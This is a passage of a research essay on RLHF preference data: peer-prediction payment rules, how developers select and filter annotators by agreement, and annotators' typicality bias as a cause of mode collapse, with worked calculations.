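An annotator who prefers B but cares only about the bonus will therefore report B only if they think a peer is more likely than not to choose it. (At exactly one half, either answer pays the same on average.) The size of the bonus doesn't affect this threshold unless the annotator dislikes misreporting. If honesty is worth $h$ to them, the threshold falls to $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{h}{2m}$. With a bonus of 10 cents and $q = 0.4$, misreporting gains only 2 cents on average, and many people would rather say what they think. However, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding any real opinion. An annotator with no opinion about a pair has nothing to misreport, so even a tiny bonus could decide their choice.

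Now suppose everyone knows that 60% of annotators prefer A, and that one annotator's preference tells you nothing more about another's. Every annotator then expects a peer to choose A with probability 0.6, so even those who prefer B have an incentive to report A. If everyone acts on the incentive, the recorded choices are 100–0 instead of 60–40. If only half of those who prefer B switch, the recorded choices are 80–20.

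This case depends heavily on everyone knowing the 60% figure. When annotators don't know which response is more popular, their own preference is evidence about it. Suppose an annotator believes that 70% of people prefer one of the two responses but has no idea which one. If they prefer B, they should think it 70% likely that B is the more popular response. They then expect an honest peer to choose B with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so answering honestly gives them the higher expected payment.

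An annotator who prefers B does better to report A if, before consulting their own taste, they were already more than 70% sure that A was the favourite. At 80%, for instance, they expect a peer to choose B with a probability of about 0.45. Payment for matching therefore distorts choices only on pairs where one response is so obviously more popular that its popularity outweighs the annotator's own reaction. On other pairs, it can help by rewarding people for reading the responses.

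The obvious favourite is the generic response for some prompts but not others. Suppose a prompt asks for a short poem about grief. Response A rhymes and compares grief to the sea. Response B describes a woman who finds her late father's soup in the freezer, with the date in his handwriting. An annotator who prefers B may well assume that most people would choose A, and report A to match them. If enough annotators do this, the data will understate how many prefer B.

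But suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. Response A recommends acting quickly and using a suitable stain remover, advice that fits almost any stain. Response B explains how to blot the wine, cover it with salt and rinse the cloth from the back. An annotator who prefers A because it is short will probably expect others to choose B, and so report B. Payment for matching then makes the specific response look more popular among annotators than it is. The payment arithmetic does not itself favour generic text, so the second claim of the causal chain depends on what annotators believe about one another.

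### Correcting for chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a payment rule for jobs such as checking pictures for objectionable content. With plain payment for matching, workers could call every picture clean and agree every time without looking. Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the amount of agreement that two workers would reach by chance. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the answers of workers $i$ and $j$ on a picture they both check, worker $i$ earns

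$$R = \mathbf{1}[x_i = x_j] - \big(h_i h_j + (1-h_i)(1-h_j)\big)$$

The first term is 1 if the two workers agree and 0 if they don't. $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the shares of other pictures that each worker called clean, counting only pictures that the two don't have in common.

Suppose 80% of the pictures are clean and a careful worker judges 90% of pictures correctly. Two careful workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Each calls a picture clean 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so they would agree by chance with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.615. Subtracting this from 0.82 gives an average score of about 0.205. Two workers who call everything clean always agree, but their chance agreement is also 1, so they score zero. Under plain matching, the lazy pair would earn 1 and the careful pair 0.82.

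Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful and honest work is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium pays more. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to guess at random, with a score of zero, but it stops being one if there is any chance that a worker's peer reliably does the job properly. The designer doesn't need to know which workers are reliable.

These results assume that each task has a true answer, which a careful worker finds more than half the time, and that the tasks look alike until a worker puts effort into them. Preference pairs fit neither assumption well. They usually have no correct answer, as Liu and colleagues point out.

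The second assumption matters more for the hypothesis. In the earlier example, everyone knows that 60% prefer A. If A is on the left of the screen, and people choose the left-hand response half the time over other pairs, the chance agreement is 0.5. An annotator who prefers B expects to score 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for reporting A and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for reporting B. The annotator still has a reason to misreport, because the correction uses an average over all pairs and the annotator can see which response is the favourite on this one.

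For the same reason, the rule can't stop annotators from all relying on the same visible feature. If they all chose the longer response, they would agree on every pair they shared. As long as the longer response was on the left half the time, their chance agreement would still be 0.5, so they would average 0.5, the most this rule can pay. The same would happen if they all chose the more generic response, so the correction doesn't penalise that strategy the way it penalises always choosing the left response.

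In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) design a payment rule specifically for comparisons and mention training language models as a use. The rule needs three items, such as responses A, B and C to one prompt. One annotator compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first annotator prefers A to B, that suggests A is strong and B is weak, so the second is relatively likely to choose C and the third relatively unlikely to. The rule therefore gives the first annotator a bonus for choosing A if the second chooses C, and a penalty for choosing A if the third chooses C. For choosing B, the first annotator gets a bonus if the third chooses C and a penalty if the second chooses C.

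Chen and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. Data on people's tastes in sushi and music didn't fully meet their assumptions, but the rule still gave a stronger incentive for honesty than for misreporting. However, the proof assumes that the items look equally good in advance. If everyone already expects A to beat C by 60–40 and expects B and C to tie, an annotator who prefers B earns more on average by choosing A. So the rule, like plain matching, fails when there is a well-known favourite.

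### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks respondents for two things: their own answer and their estimate of how everyone else will answer. An answer then scores

$$\log \frac{\text{share of respondents who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it}}$$

Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, an answer scores above zero if it is more common than the geometric mean of the group's predictions (an average that multiplies numbers instead of adding them), even if only a minority gave it. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) contrasts this with paying for the most popular answer, which gives people a reason to lie whenever they suspect they are in the minority.

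The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. People who prefer B usually give a higher estimate of B's popularity than people who prefer A do. They should therefore expect the group's average prediction for B to be too low, making B surprisingly common. Those who prefer A should expect the same of A.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, and both camps slightly overestimate how many people share their taste. All the numbers here are invented.

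| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction by annotators who prefer A | 70% | 30% |
| Prediction by annotators who prefer B | 55% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of all predictions | 63.6% | 35.3% |
| Actual share | 60% | 40% |
| Score (natural logarithm) | −0.06 | +0.13 |

The annotators who prefer B correctly believe they are in the minority, but they still score higher by reporting B. Under plain matching, they would have reported A. The annotators who prefer A get a negative score, although reporting A was their best choice given what they believed. Weaver and Prelec compare this to an exam, where two people who disagree can't both be right, but each does best by writing down the answer they believe.

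If everyone knew that the split was 60–40, both camps would predict it exactly, and both answers would score $\log 1 = 0$. Respondents would no longer gain by reporting A, but they wouldn't gain by being honest either, so the result would depend on their goodwill.

The theorem behind the method assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and form a large group. It implies that people with the same preference make identical predictions, which real people don't do. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the assumptions are unlikely to hold in any survey and that the game has equilibria other than the honest one, so they tested whether the method worked anyway.

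In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had made up 24 of these. Under the truth serum, the third of participants with the highest scores earned $25. In the control group, a random third earned $25. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Participants under the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items than the control group and about as many of the real ones, even when they were paid the 10 cents. They also took longer to answer, 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds.

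Some of this could be due to the instructions, which told participants that the scoring rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it. But in another experiment, people received the payments without any explanation and still claimed to recognise fewer made-up items as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the scores themselves. The experiments are decent evidence that the method discourages false claims. They are weaker evidence about preference data, where people are tempted to agree with others rather than to look knowledgeable, and where there are no made-up items to expose a false report.

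The method also makes more work for annotators, who would have to predict everyone else's choices on each pair as well as make their own. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that its guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer each question. Weaver and Prelec reply in effect that answering honestly still earns the best score on average in small groups, though the scores are less stable.

Such drawbacks matter less when the respondents are language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict the answer of a third. An answer that the second model could easily have predicted adds little information, so it gets a low score. Under plain matching, an easily predicted answer is the safest choice.

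## Where agreement enters preference data

Paying annotators for matching answers can push them towards the answer they expect others to give. However, published accounts of preference data mostly describe developers choosing annotators for their agreement or deleting votes that disagree.

### Payment

None of the papers cited below documents a bonus for giving the same answer as another annotator. But developers often hire annotators through vendors such as Scale AI, and a vendor could pay such a bonus without it appearing in a paper about the dataset.

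In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that current quality control relies on an honour code or laborious expert checks. Their evidence about pay is anecdotal. They quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the annotation platform Outlier and said that people who tried to cheat lost their access and pay. The relevant detail, how the platform identified the cheats, is missing from the quoted remark.

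Liu, Cai and colleagues propose a bonus for passing "golden questions", pairs with a known answer mixed in among the ordinary ones, and they tested the idea on Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Their theory implies that golden questions should have a highly certain answer and look like the other questions. The first requirement makes this bonus much safer than paying annotators to match a peer. An annotator who prefers an unusual poem to a conventional one should lose nothing by choosing it, because a pair that divides people makes a bad golden question. A nervous annotator might still choose the more conventional response in every pair. Since a reward model is used to pick the golden questions, an answer may also count as certain partly because of earlier annotators' choices.

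### Selection

The best-known example of selecting labelers by agreement is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI recruited candidates through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Its researchers flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses, and ranked several responses to other prompts by quality. Candidates did the same tasks, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' answers matched their own. The researchers also graded responses that the candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

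Meta screened annotators more strictly for *Llama 2* (2023). One of its four tests had 31 questions, and candidates passed only if they agreed with Meta's own team on more than 26. If the questions are independent, the careful annotator with unusual tastes from the first section, who agrees with an expert 70% of the time, has about a 2% chance of passing this test. Someone who agrees 90% of the time has about an 80% chance.

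*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a third case, a project by Menick and colleagues that used a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts. In all three cases, the standard was the judgement of researchers or experts rather than the most popular answer, so it does not necessarily favour generic responses.

Anthropic didn't select its annotators by agreement in 2022, but it did leave out comparisons where the annotator had expressed only the weakest available preference, Chalkidis (2025) reports in *Decoding Alignment*. Chalkidis surveyed the public documents on six model families from five companies. He found no further information on how OpenAI chose annotators for GPT-4 and later GPT models. He found only broad statements in Google's documents on Gemini, and little in Anthropic's documents on Claude 3 and 4 beyond the fact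 that the company works with data-work platforms. The detailed accounts of selection are therefore old and may not describe what these companies do now.

### Filtering

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have unusually well-documented filters. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response. The researchers kept only the three annotations that agreed most with each other.

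Scale AI, which supplied about 1,000 annotators, also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered untrustworthy. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Altogether, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Some of these were presumably careless, so the figure doesn't measure how much sincere disagreement they threw away.

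Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The careful workers in the previous section's example agreed 82% of the time when chance would give 61.5%, so their kappa is 0.53. HelpSteer2 uses a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of 3 points counts nine times as much as a gap of 1.

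Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after the last filter. Some of the first rise may have come from better annotation, because the researchers also clarified their guidelines. But deleting the ratings with the most disagreement will raise the kappa of almost any dataset, whether or not those ratings were mistakes.

The annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) again kept the three most similar votes and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. They excluded the 10% of pairs where those three votes spanned more than 2 points, and another 22% where the average rounded to 0.

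Under these rules, the surviving votes on each pair in the final dataset all favour the same response. Since nobody can vote 0, three votes that span 2 points or less can favour different responses only if they are a mixture of −1s and 1s. Their average is then a third of a point from 0, which rounds to 0, so the pair is dropped. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs and a kappa of 0.878, compared with 0.489 for the raw votes.

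Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 samples labeled by over 6,400 annotators. They published the samples with an average of 0 but didn't train reward models on them. They think large disagreement suggests that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. A developer might want to treat these two cases differently, but the filter removes both.

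Other recent projects have similar rules. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label each item in a benchmark that tests reward models on text, images, video and audio, and they discarded 15% of instances for conflicting preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes collecting three votes per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement as routine. Two votes out of three is 67%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. The guide is a secondary source and doesn't show how many developers follow the rule.

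Annotators can also learn to agree before the main labelling begins. For a dataset of video comparisons, *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes five professional annotators who rated a pilot batch of 200 pairs separately, then discussed their disagreements to "unify their subjective standards". They repeated this until their agreement stabilised. The discussions taught them what their colleagues would say, even though nobody paid them to agree.

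None of these filters can work on a pair that only one person has labelled, and this may be the usual case. *ResponseRank* (2025) starts from a dataset with four votes per pair and keeps one at random to simulate typical data collection for RLHF.

### Five votes and a unanimous label

A simplified example shows what filtering does to a slight preference. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and five of them vote independently. At least three votes must be for the same response, so the developer keeps three that agree and discards the other two. The kept label is A whenever at least three of the five voted for it:

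$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.683$$

Over many pairs like this one, the kept label favours A 68.3% of the time, although only 60% of annotators prefer it. In the other 31.7%, the label favours the response that most annotators like less. The three remaining votes are unanimous in both cases, so nothing in the filtered data distinguishes this pair from one where everybody prefers A.

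Discarding whole pairs has a larger effect. If three people vote on each pair, all three choose A with probability 0.216 and B with probability 0.064. A developer who keeps only unanimous pairs discards the other 72%, and A wins 77.1% of those that remain.

| | 60% of annotators prefer A | 80% of annotators prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair: labels favouring A | 60% | 80% |
| Five votes, three agreeing votes kept: labels favouring A | 68.3% | 94.2% |
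| Three votes, unanimous pairs only: labels favouring A | 77.1% | 98.5% |
| Share of pairs that survive the unanimity rule | 28% | 52% |

The last row shows a second effect. Pairs with a clear favourite survive filtering more often, so they make up a larger share of the filtered dataset than of the original. This exaggerates the majority's preference before reward model training begins, even if no annotator behaves strategically. A later section covers the consequences for the trained model.

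The example overstates how often HelpSteer2 used its fourth and fifth ratings. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so only about a fifth had five. The others had three ratings that were already within 2 points of each other.

### What annotators disagree about

Whether this filtering removes mistakes or differences in taste depends on why annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the individual votes in HelpSteer2, including the pairs that the filters had removed, and in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who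 rated it significantly better.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
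| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One request was for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". One response begins "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays", and the other begins "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing". Calling a vote for either response a mistake would be odd.

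Unlike the other rows, the last row covers disagreements that are partly about who read more carefully, such as when only one of three annotators notices a made-up fact in a response. But errors played a part in at most a quarter of the diverging pairs. The percentages are rough because they come from small samples. To test the categories, three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

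This is good evidence that filters on agreement remove a lot of sincere disagreement about style, but it doesn't establish that the discarded votes favoured less generic responses. A vote for a 53-word answer over a 356-word one could be a vote for the more generic response or the less generic one. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual annotations, so somebody could check which of the two responses was more generic and which one the discarded votes favoured.

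### The case for discarding votes

Annotators get tired, lack expertise or click at random. Liu and colleagues, who modeled annotators' contracts, cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, although some of that noise may be sincere disagreement. They also cite experiments in which noisy labels made the trained model worse.

HelpSteer2 provides some support for filtering. A reward model based on Llama 3 70B and trained on its 10,000 or so pairs picked the better response 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The same base model reached only 73.9% when Wang and colleagues trained it on Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset, and 66.1% on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. But HelpSteer2 also included responses from newer, stronger models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to filtering. RewardBench also assumes that one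 response in each pair is better, so it can't show whether a reward model has lost information about pairs people disagree on.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, provide evidence that removing unreliable annotators can change the result. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to very similar items on a 100-point scale, and called them inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Ratings were inconsistent in 19.9% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

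In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators therefore made the verdicts stricter, flipping the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

Those flips show that a quality filter can shift results in a particular direction, but not that the original labels were right. The direction may also be partly an artefact of the measure. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who answers at random averages about 50. If most of the prompts are fairly harmful, these two kinds of careless annotator would produce the same pattern, even if the careful annotators all had similar opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such a filter improves reward models. The filter checks only whether annotators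 are consistent with themselves, so someone with unusual but stable views would pass.

Whether annotators disagree about a pair can also depend on how they are asked to judge it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students label 720 items from Anthropic's data, with two students per item. The students compared the two responses in one task and rated each response separately in another. Dropping the items with the largest disagreements raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons and from 0.48 to 0.70 for separate ratings. But the items that produced large disagreements in one task mostly didn't in the other, with an overlap of 0.25.

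A developer who asked the question differently could therefore discard a largely different set of items. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends mostly on the task and the annotators. But random carelessness would also produce a low overlap, and two votes per item are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Checking annotators against themselves

Under Liu and colleagues' alternative, self-consistency monitoring, annotators label some pairs twice and the developer counts how often they make the same choice. As before, $\eta$ is the share of pairs that the annotator treats with care; on the rest, they choose at random. Even a careful annotator may waver, so the model assumes that with probability $\delta$ their second choice is a random guess. The probability of the same choice twice is then

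$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, an annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs repeats their choice 92.8% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% repeats it 86% of the time. If an expert checks the same two annotators, and the alignment between their preferences and the expert's, $\bar{c}$, is 0.4, they agree with the expert 69% and 66% of the time. The gap between them is less than half as large, and chance causes more variation in a rate near 70% than in one near 90%. To estimate their care with the same precision, the developer therefore needs about 16 times as many expert-checked pairs as repeated pairs for the first annotator and about 9 times as many for the second.

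Liu and colleagues used four real datasets to calculate how many pairs an expert would have to check to tell good annotators from bad ones. Three of the datasets required between 100 and 500 checks, even under optimistic assumptions. An annotator might label 1,000 pairs a week, so a company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling. The fourth dataset required far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear favourite.

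How well the alternative works depends on $\delta$, and people may be less consistent than Liu and colleagues hope. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices, so $\eta(1-\delta)$ is 0.36. If all ten were fully careful, $1-\delta$ would also be 0.36, and the self-check would be slightly less informative than the expert in the example. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". This was a small test on one kind of task, but it suggests that developers should repeat pairs the annotator feels strongly about.

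Self-consistency has one clear advantage for reducing bland output, since annotators don't have to guess what anyone else would choose. But an annotator can repeat every choice perfectly without reading the responses, by always picking the longer one.

### When agreement is a sound measure

Coyne argues that annotators can have three roles, and that agreement is a reasonable check when they stand in for the designers or report facts, but not when they represent people's tastes.

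In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' standards to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences". Selecting annotators who agreed with the researchers was consistent with that aim.

In the evidence model, annotators provide independent information. A majority label may be enough when that information concerns a fact, such as whether an answer is true, but when it concerns what a community prefers, the developer needs to know how many people chose each response. Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 work as an example of this model because the company let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

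In the authority model, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public. A developer who removed those who disagreed would undermine the reason for asking them. An example of this model is "jury learning", which lets a developer set which groups' judgements count and in what proportions.

A developer can need more than one of these models for a single dataset. When annotators disagree because some of them missed a false statement, the developer can reasonably look for a consensus. When they disagree about headings, the developer may have a house style for them to follow. For the two "Jabberwocky" recipes, a consensus would be meaningful only if the developer wanted to impose its own taste in nonsense verse. HelpSteer's filters apply one rule to all three kinds of disagreement. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable model for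 each.

Under the three models, annotators could also report the expected answer without being paid to do so. One of Coyne's sample instructions, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", explicitly asks for a prediction about others. Vaguer instructions may have a similar effect on some people. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that an annotator couldn't tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement.

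### AI judges

Developers who replace human annotators with language models often choose models by how well they agree with people. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), a study of AI-generated insights about data, four people with extensive experience in data science and visualisation compared outputs, and the researchers combined their preferences into a consensus ranking. They chose the AI judge whose ranking correlated best with this consensus and used its verdicts as the reference. They also measured how well the four people agreed, to check that the consensus was reliable. If one of the four had distinctive tastes, a judge that matched them would probably be passed over for one closer to the group's average.

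*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* likewise recommends AI judges as a cheap option that agrees with people 85–90% of the time. But Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than their human annotators did, which they take as a possible sign of bias and a lack of diversity. A developer who collects votes from several models may therefore find little disagreement to filter out, even on pairs that would divide people.

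## Annotators' liking for familiar text

An annotator who earns a flat rate, and whose choices nobody compares with anyone else's, may still pick the blander of two responses because they like it better. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this liking for familiar text, or typicality bias, is a basic cause of mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few responses although many others would be as good. If so, models would still repeat responses such as the joke about the mugged coffee even if developers stopped paying, selecting and filtering for agreement.

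### The psychology of familiarity

Zhang and colleagues cite older psychological research and ran no psychological experiments of their own. The research they cite includes work on the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like words, faces or sounds more just from meeting them repeatedly, and on processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) proposes that the more easily people process an object, the more they like it. A sentence that ends as expected is easy to process, and a reader may mistake that ease for quality.

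Zhang and colleagues' third source is schema congruity theory, which they take to predict that people accept something less critically when it fits their schemas. A schema is a person's general idea of a category, such as what a joke is normally like.

This research only partly supports the claim that people prefer the familiar. Liking tends to rise over the first exposures and then fall, and an annotator on the fortieth bulleted list of the day may be well past the peak. *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989), one of the cited papers on schemas, even gives some evidence against the claim. Its three experiments with new products fitted the theory that people rate a moderately unusual product above both a conventional one and a very strange one. If the same holds for jokes, annotators should prefer a slightly surprising joke to the standard one.

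People's preference for the familiar seems to depend on perceived risk. Campbell and Goodstein (2001), in *The Moderating Effect of Perceived Risk on Consumers' Evaluations of Product Incongruity*, found that people preferred a moderately unusual product only when they saw no real risk in the choice, and preferred the conventional one when the purchase seemed risky. The study was about purchases, not chatbot ratings, but an annotator who could lose work over an odd rating also faces a risk. That annotator might avoid mildly surprising text when rating for pay, even if they might enjoy it as a reader.

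### Adding typicality to the reward

Zhang and colleagues express their hypothesis by splitting the reward into parts:

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The first part, $u(x,y)$, is the true utility, meaning how well response $y$ does what prompt $x$ asks for. The second is the logarithm of the response's probability under the base model, which measures typicality because base models give familiar text a higher probability. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The formula omits Zhang and colleagues' noise term because that term depends only on the prompt and so cancels out when an annotator compares two responses.

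When two responses are equally useful, the typicality term alone determines how often each wins. If A is twice as probable as B under the base model, the odds of annotators choosing A over B would be 2 to 1 at $\alpha = 1$, about 1.4 to 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and even at $\alpha = 0$.

### Estimating the bias

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of responses with the same true utility. They used the original HelpSteer dataset, in which annotators rated 37,120 responses on correctness and helpfulness, among other qualities. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the true utility and helpfulness as the reward. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Then they fit a logistic regression that used the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating.

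The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When two responses differ by one standard deviation in predictability, the more predictable one therefore gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% or 60% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor, $\alpha$ fell to 0.46 and 0.49. The biases are modest, but chance alone would almost never produce them.

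They also ran a simpler check on four more datasets, taking 2,500 pairs from each. They counted how often the preferred response was also the more probable one under each of five base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. A sample of 2,500 has a margin of error of about two points, so the lowest rate could be due to chance. More importantly, this check doesn't hold correctness or anything else constant. If better responses tend to be more predictable, the rates would exceed 50% even if annotators had no bias toward familiar text.

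The rates were lowest, at 51.6% to 56.4%, for a dataset of human choices between summaries. They were higher, at 57.5% to 60.2%, for UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 made the choices. Nobody paid GPT-4 to match a peer, so choices can favour predictable text without that incentive. GPT-4 also isn't subject to mere exposure in the way people are, so this pattern may not depend on human psychology either. GPT-4 could have learned it from human preferences in its training, or the predictable responses could have been better.

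Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, examined whether training gives models this preference. They had the model from each training stage of two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, judge 200 pairs of short stories. The OLMo-2 base model, which had not been trained on any preference pairs, already favoured the more predictable story by two or three percentage points in an average pair. Later training barely changed this. Zephyr's base model had no such preference, and after DPO the model slightly favoured the less predictable story.

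The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out a small effect. The upper bound on any shift towards the predictable story was 2.7 points for an average pair. But if preference data strongly rewarded familiar fiction, models trained on that data would probably develop a stronger preference for such fiction.

Reward models provide some evidence on the other side. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that the models overvalued frequent tokens. This was only a tendency, since one of the models gave some of its highest scores to "felicity" and "sonder". A preference for common words in one-word answers also may not carry over to whole jokes or stories.

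### How the bias sharpens a model's output

The formula for the optimal model in the first section shows what a positive $\alpha$ would do in training. With Zhang and colleagues' reward, it becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential of $(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. Combining the two powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

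$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}, \quad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

For example, suppose the base model tells one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 3, and the trained model tells the more common joke $2^3$, or 8, times as often as the other. With the same $\gamma$, if the base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the trained model tells them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

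If $\alpha$ is zero, $\gamma$ is 1 and the proportions don't change, however small $\beta$ is. In this model, preference training reduces the variety among equally good responses only if annotators prefer the typical ones.

Typicality bias can change which joke the model favours only if the jokes are close in quality. If the rarer joke is better by more than $\alpha \ln 2$, or about $0.69\alpha$, its total reward is higher and a small enough $\beta$ makes the trained model favour it. Typicality bias therefore has most influence where annotators see little difference in quality between responses, which is probably common with jokes about coffee.

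### Why 0.57 can't go straight into the formula

The value of 3 for $\gamma$ is only an illustration. The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly to calculate $\gamma$, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum over its tokens. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the difference between the sums is 100 times the difference between the averages, so the weight in the formula should be 0.0057.

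Converting the weight makes a large difference at realistic values of $\beta$. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained some comparison models on other datasets, with $\beta$ at 0.2 for DPO and 0.005 for RLHF. At 0.2, inserting 0.57 directly would give a $\gamma$ of 3.85 and turn the 2 to 1 ratio into 14 to 1, while the converted weight gives a $\gamma$ of 1.03 and hardly changes the ratio. At 0.005, the converted weight gives a $\gamma$ of 2.14 and a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

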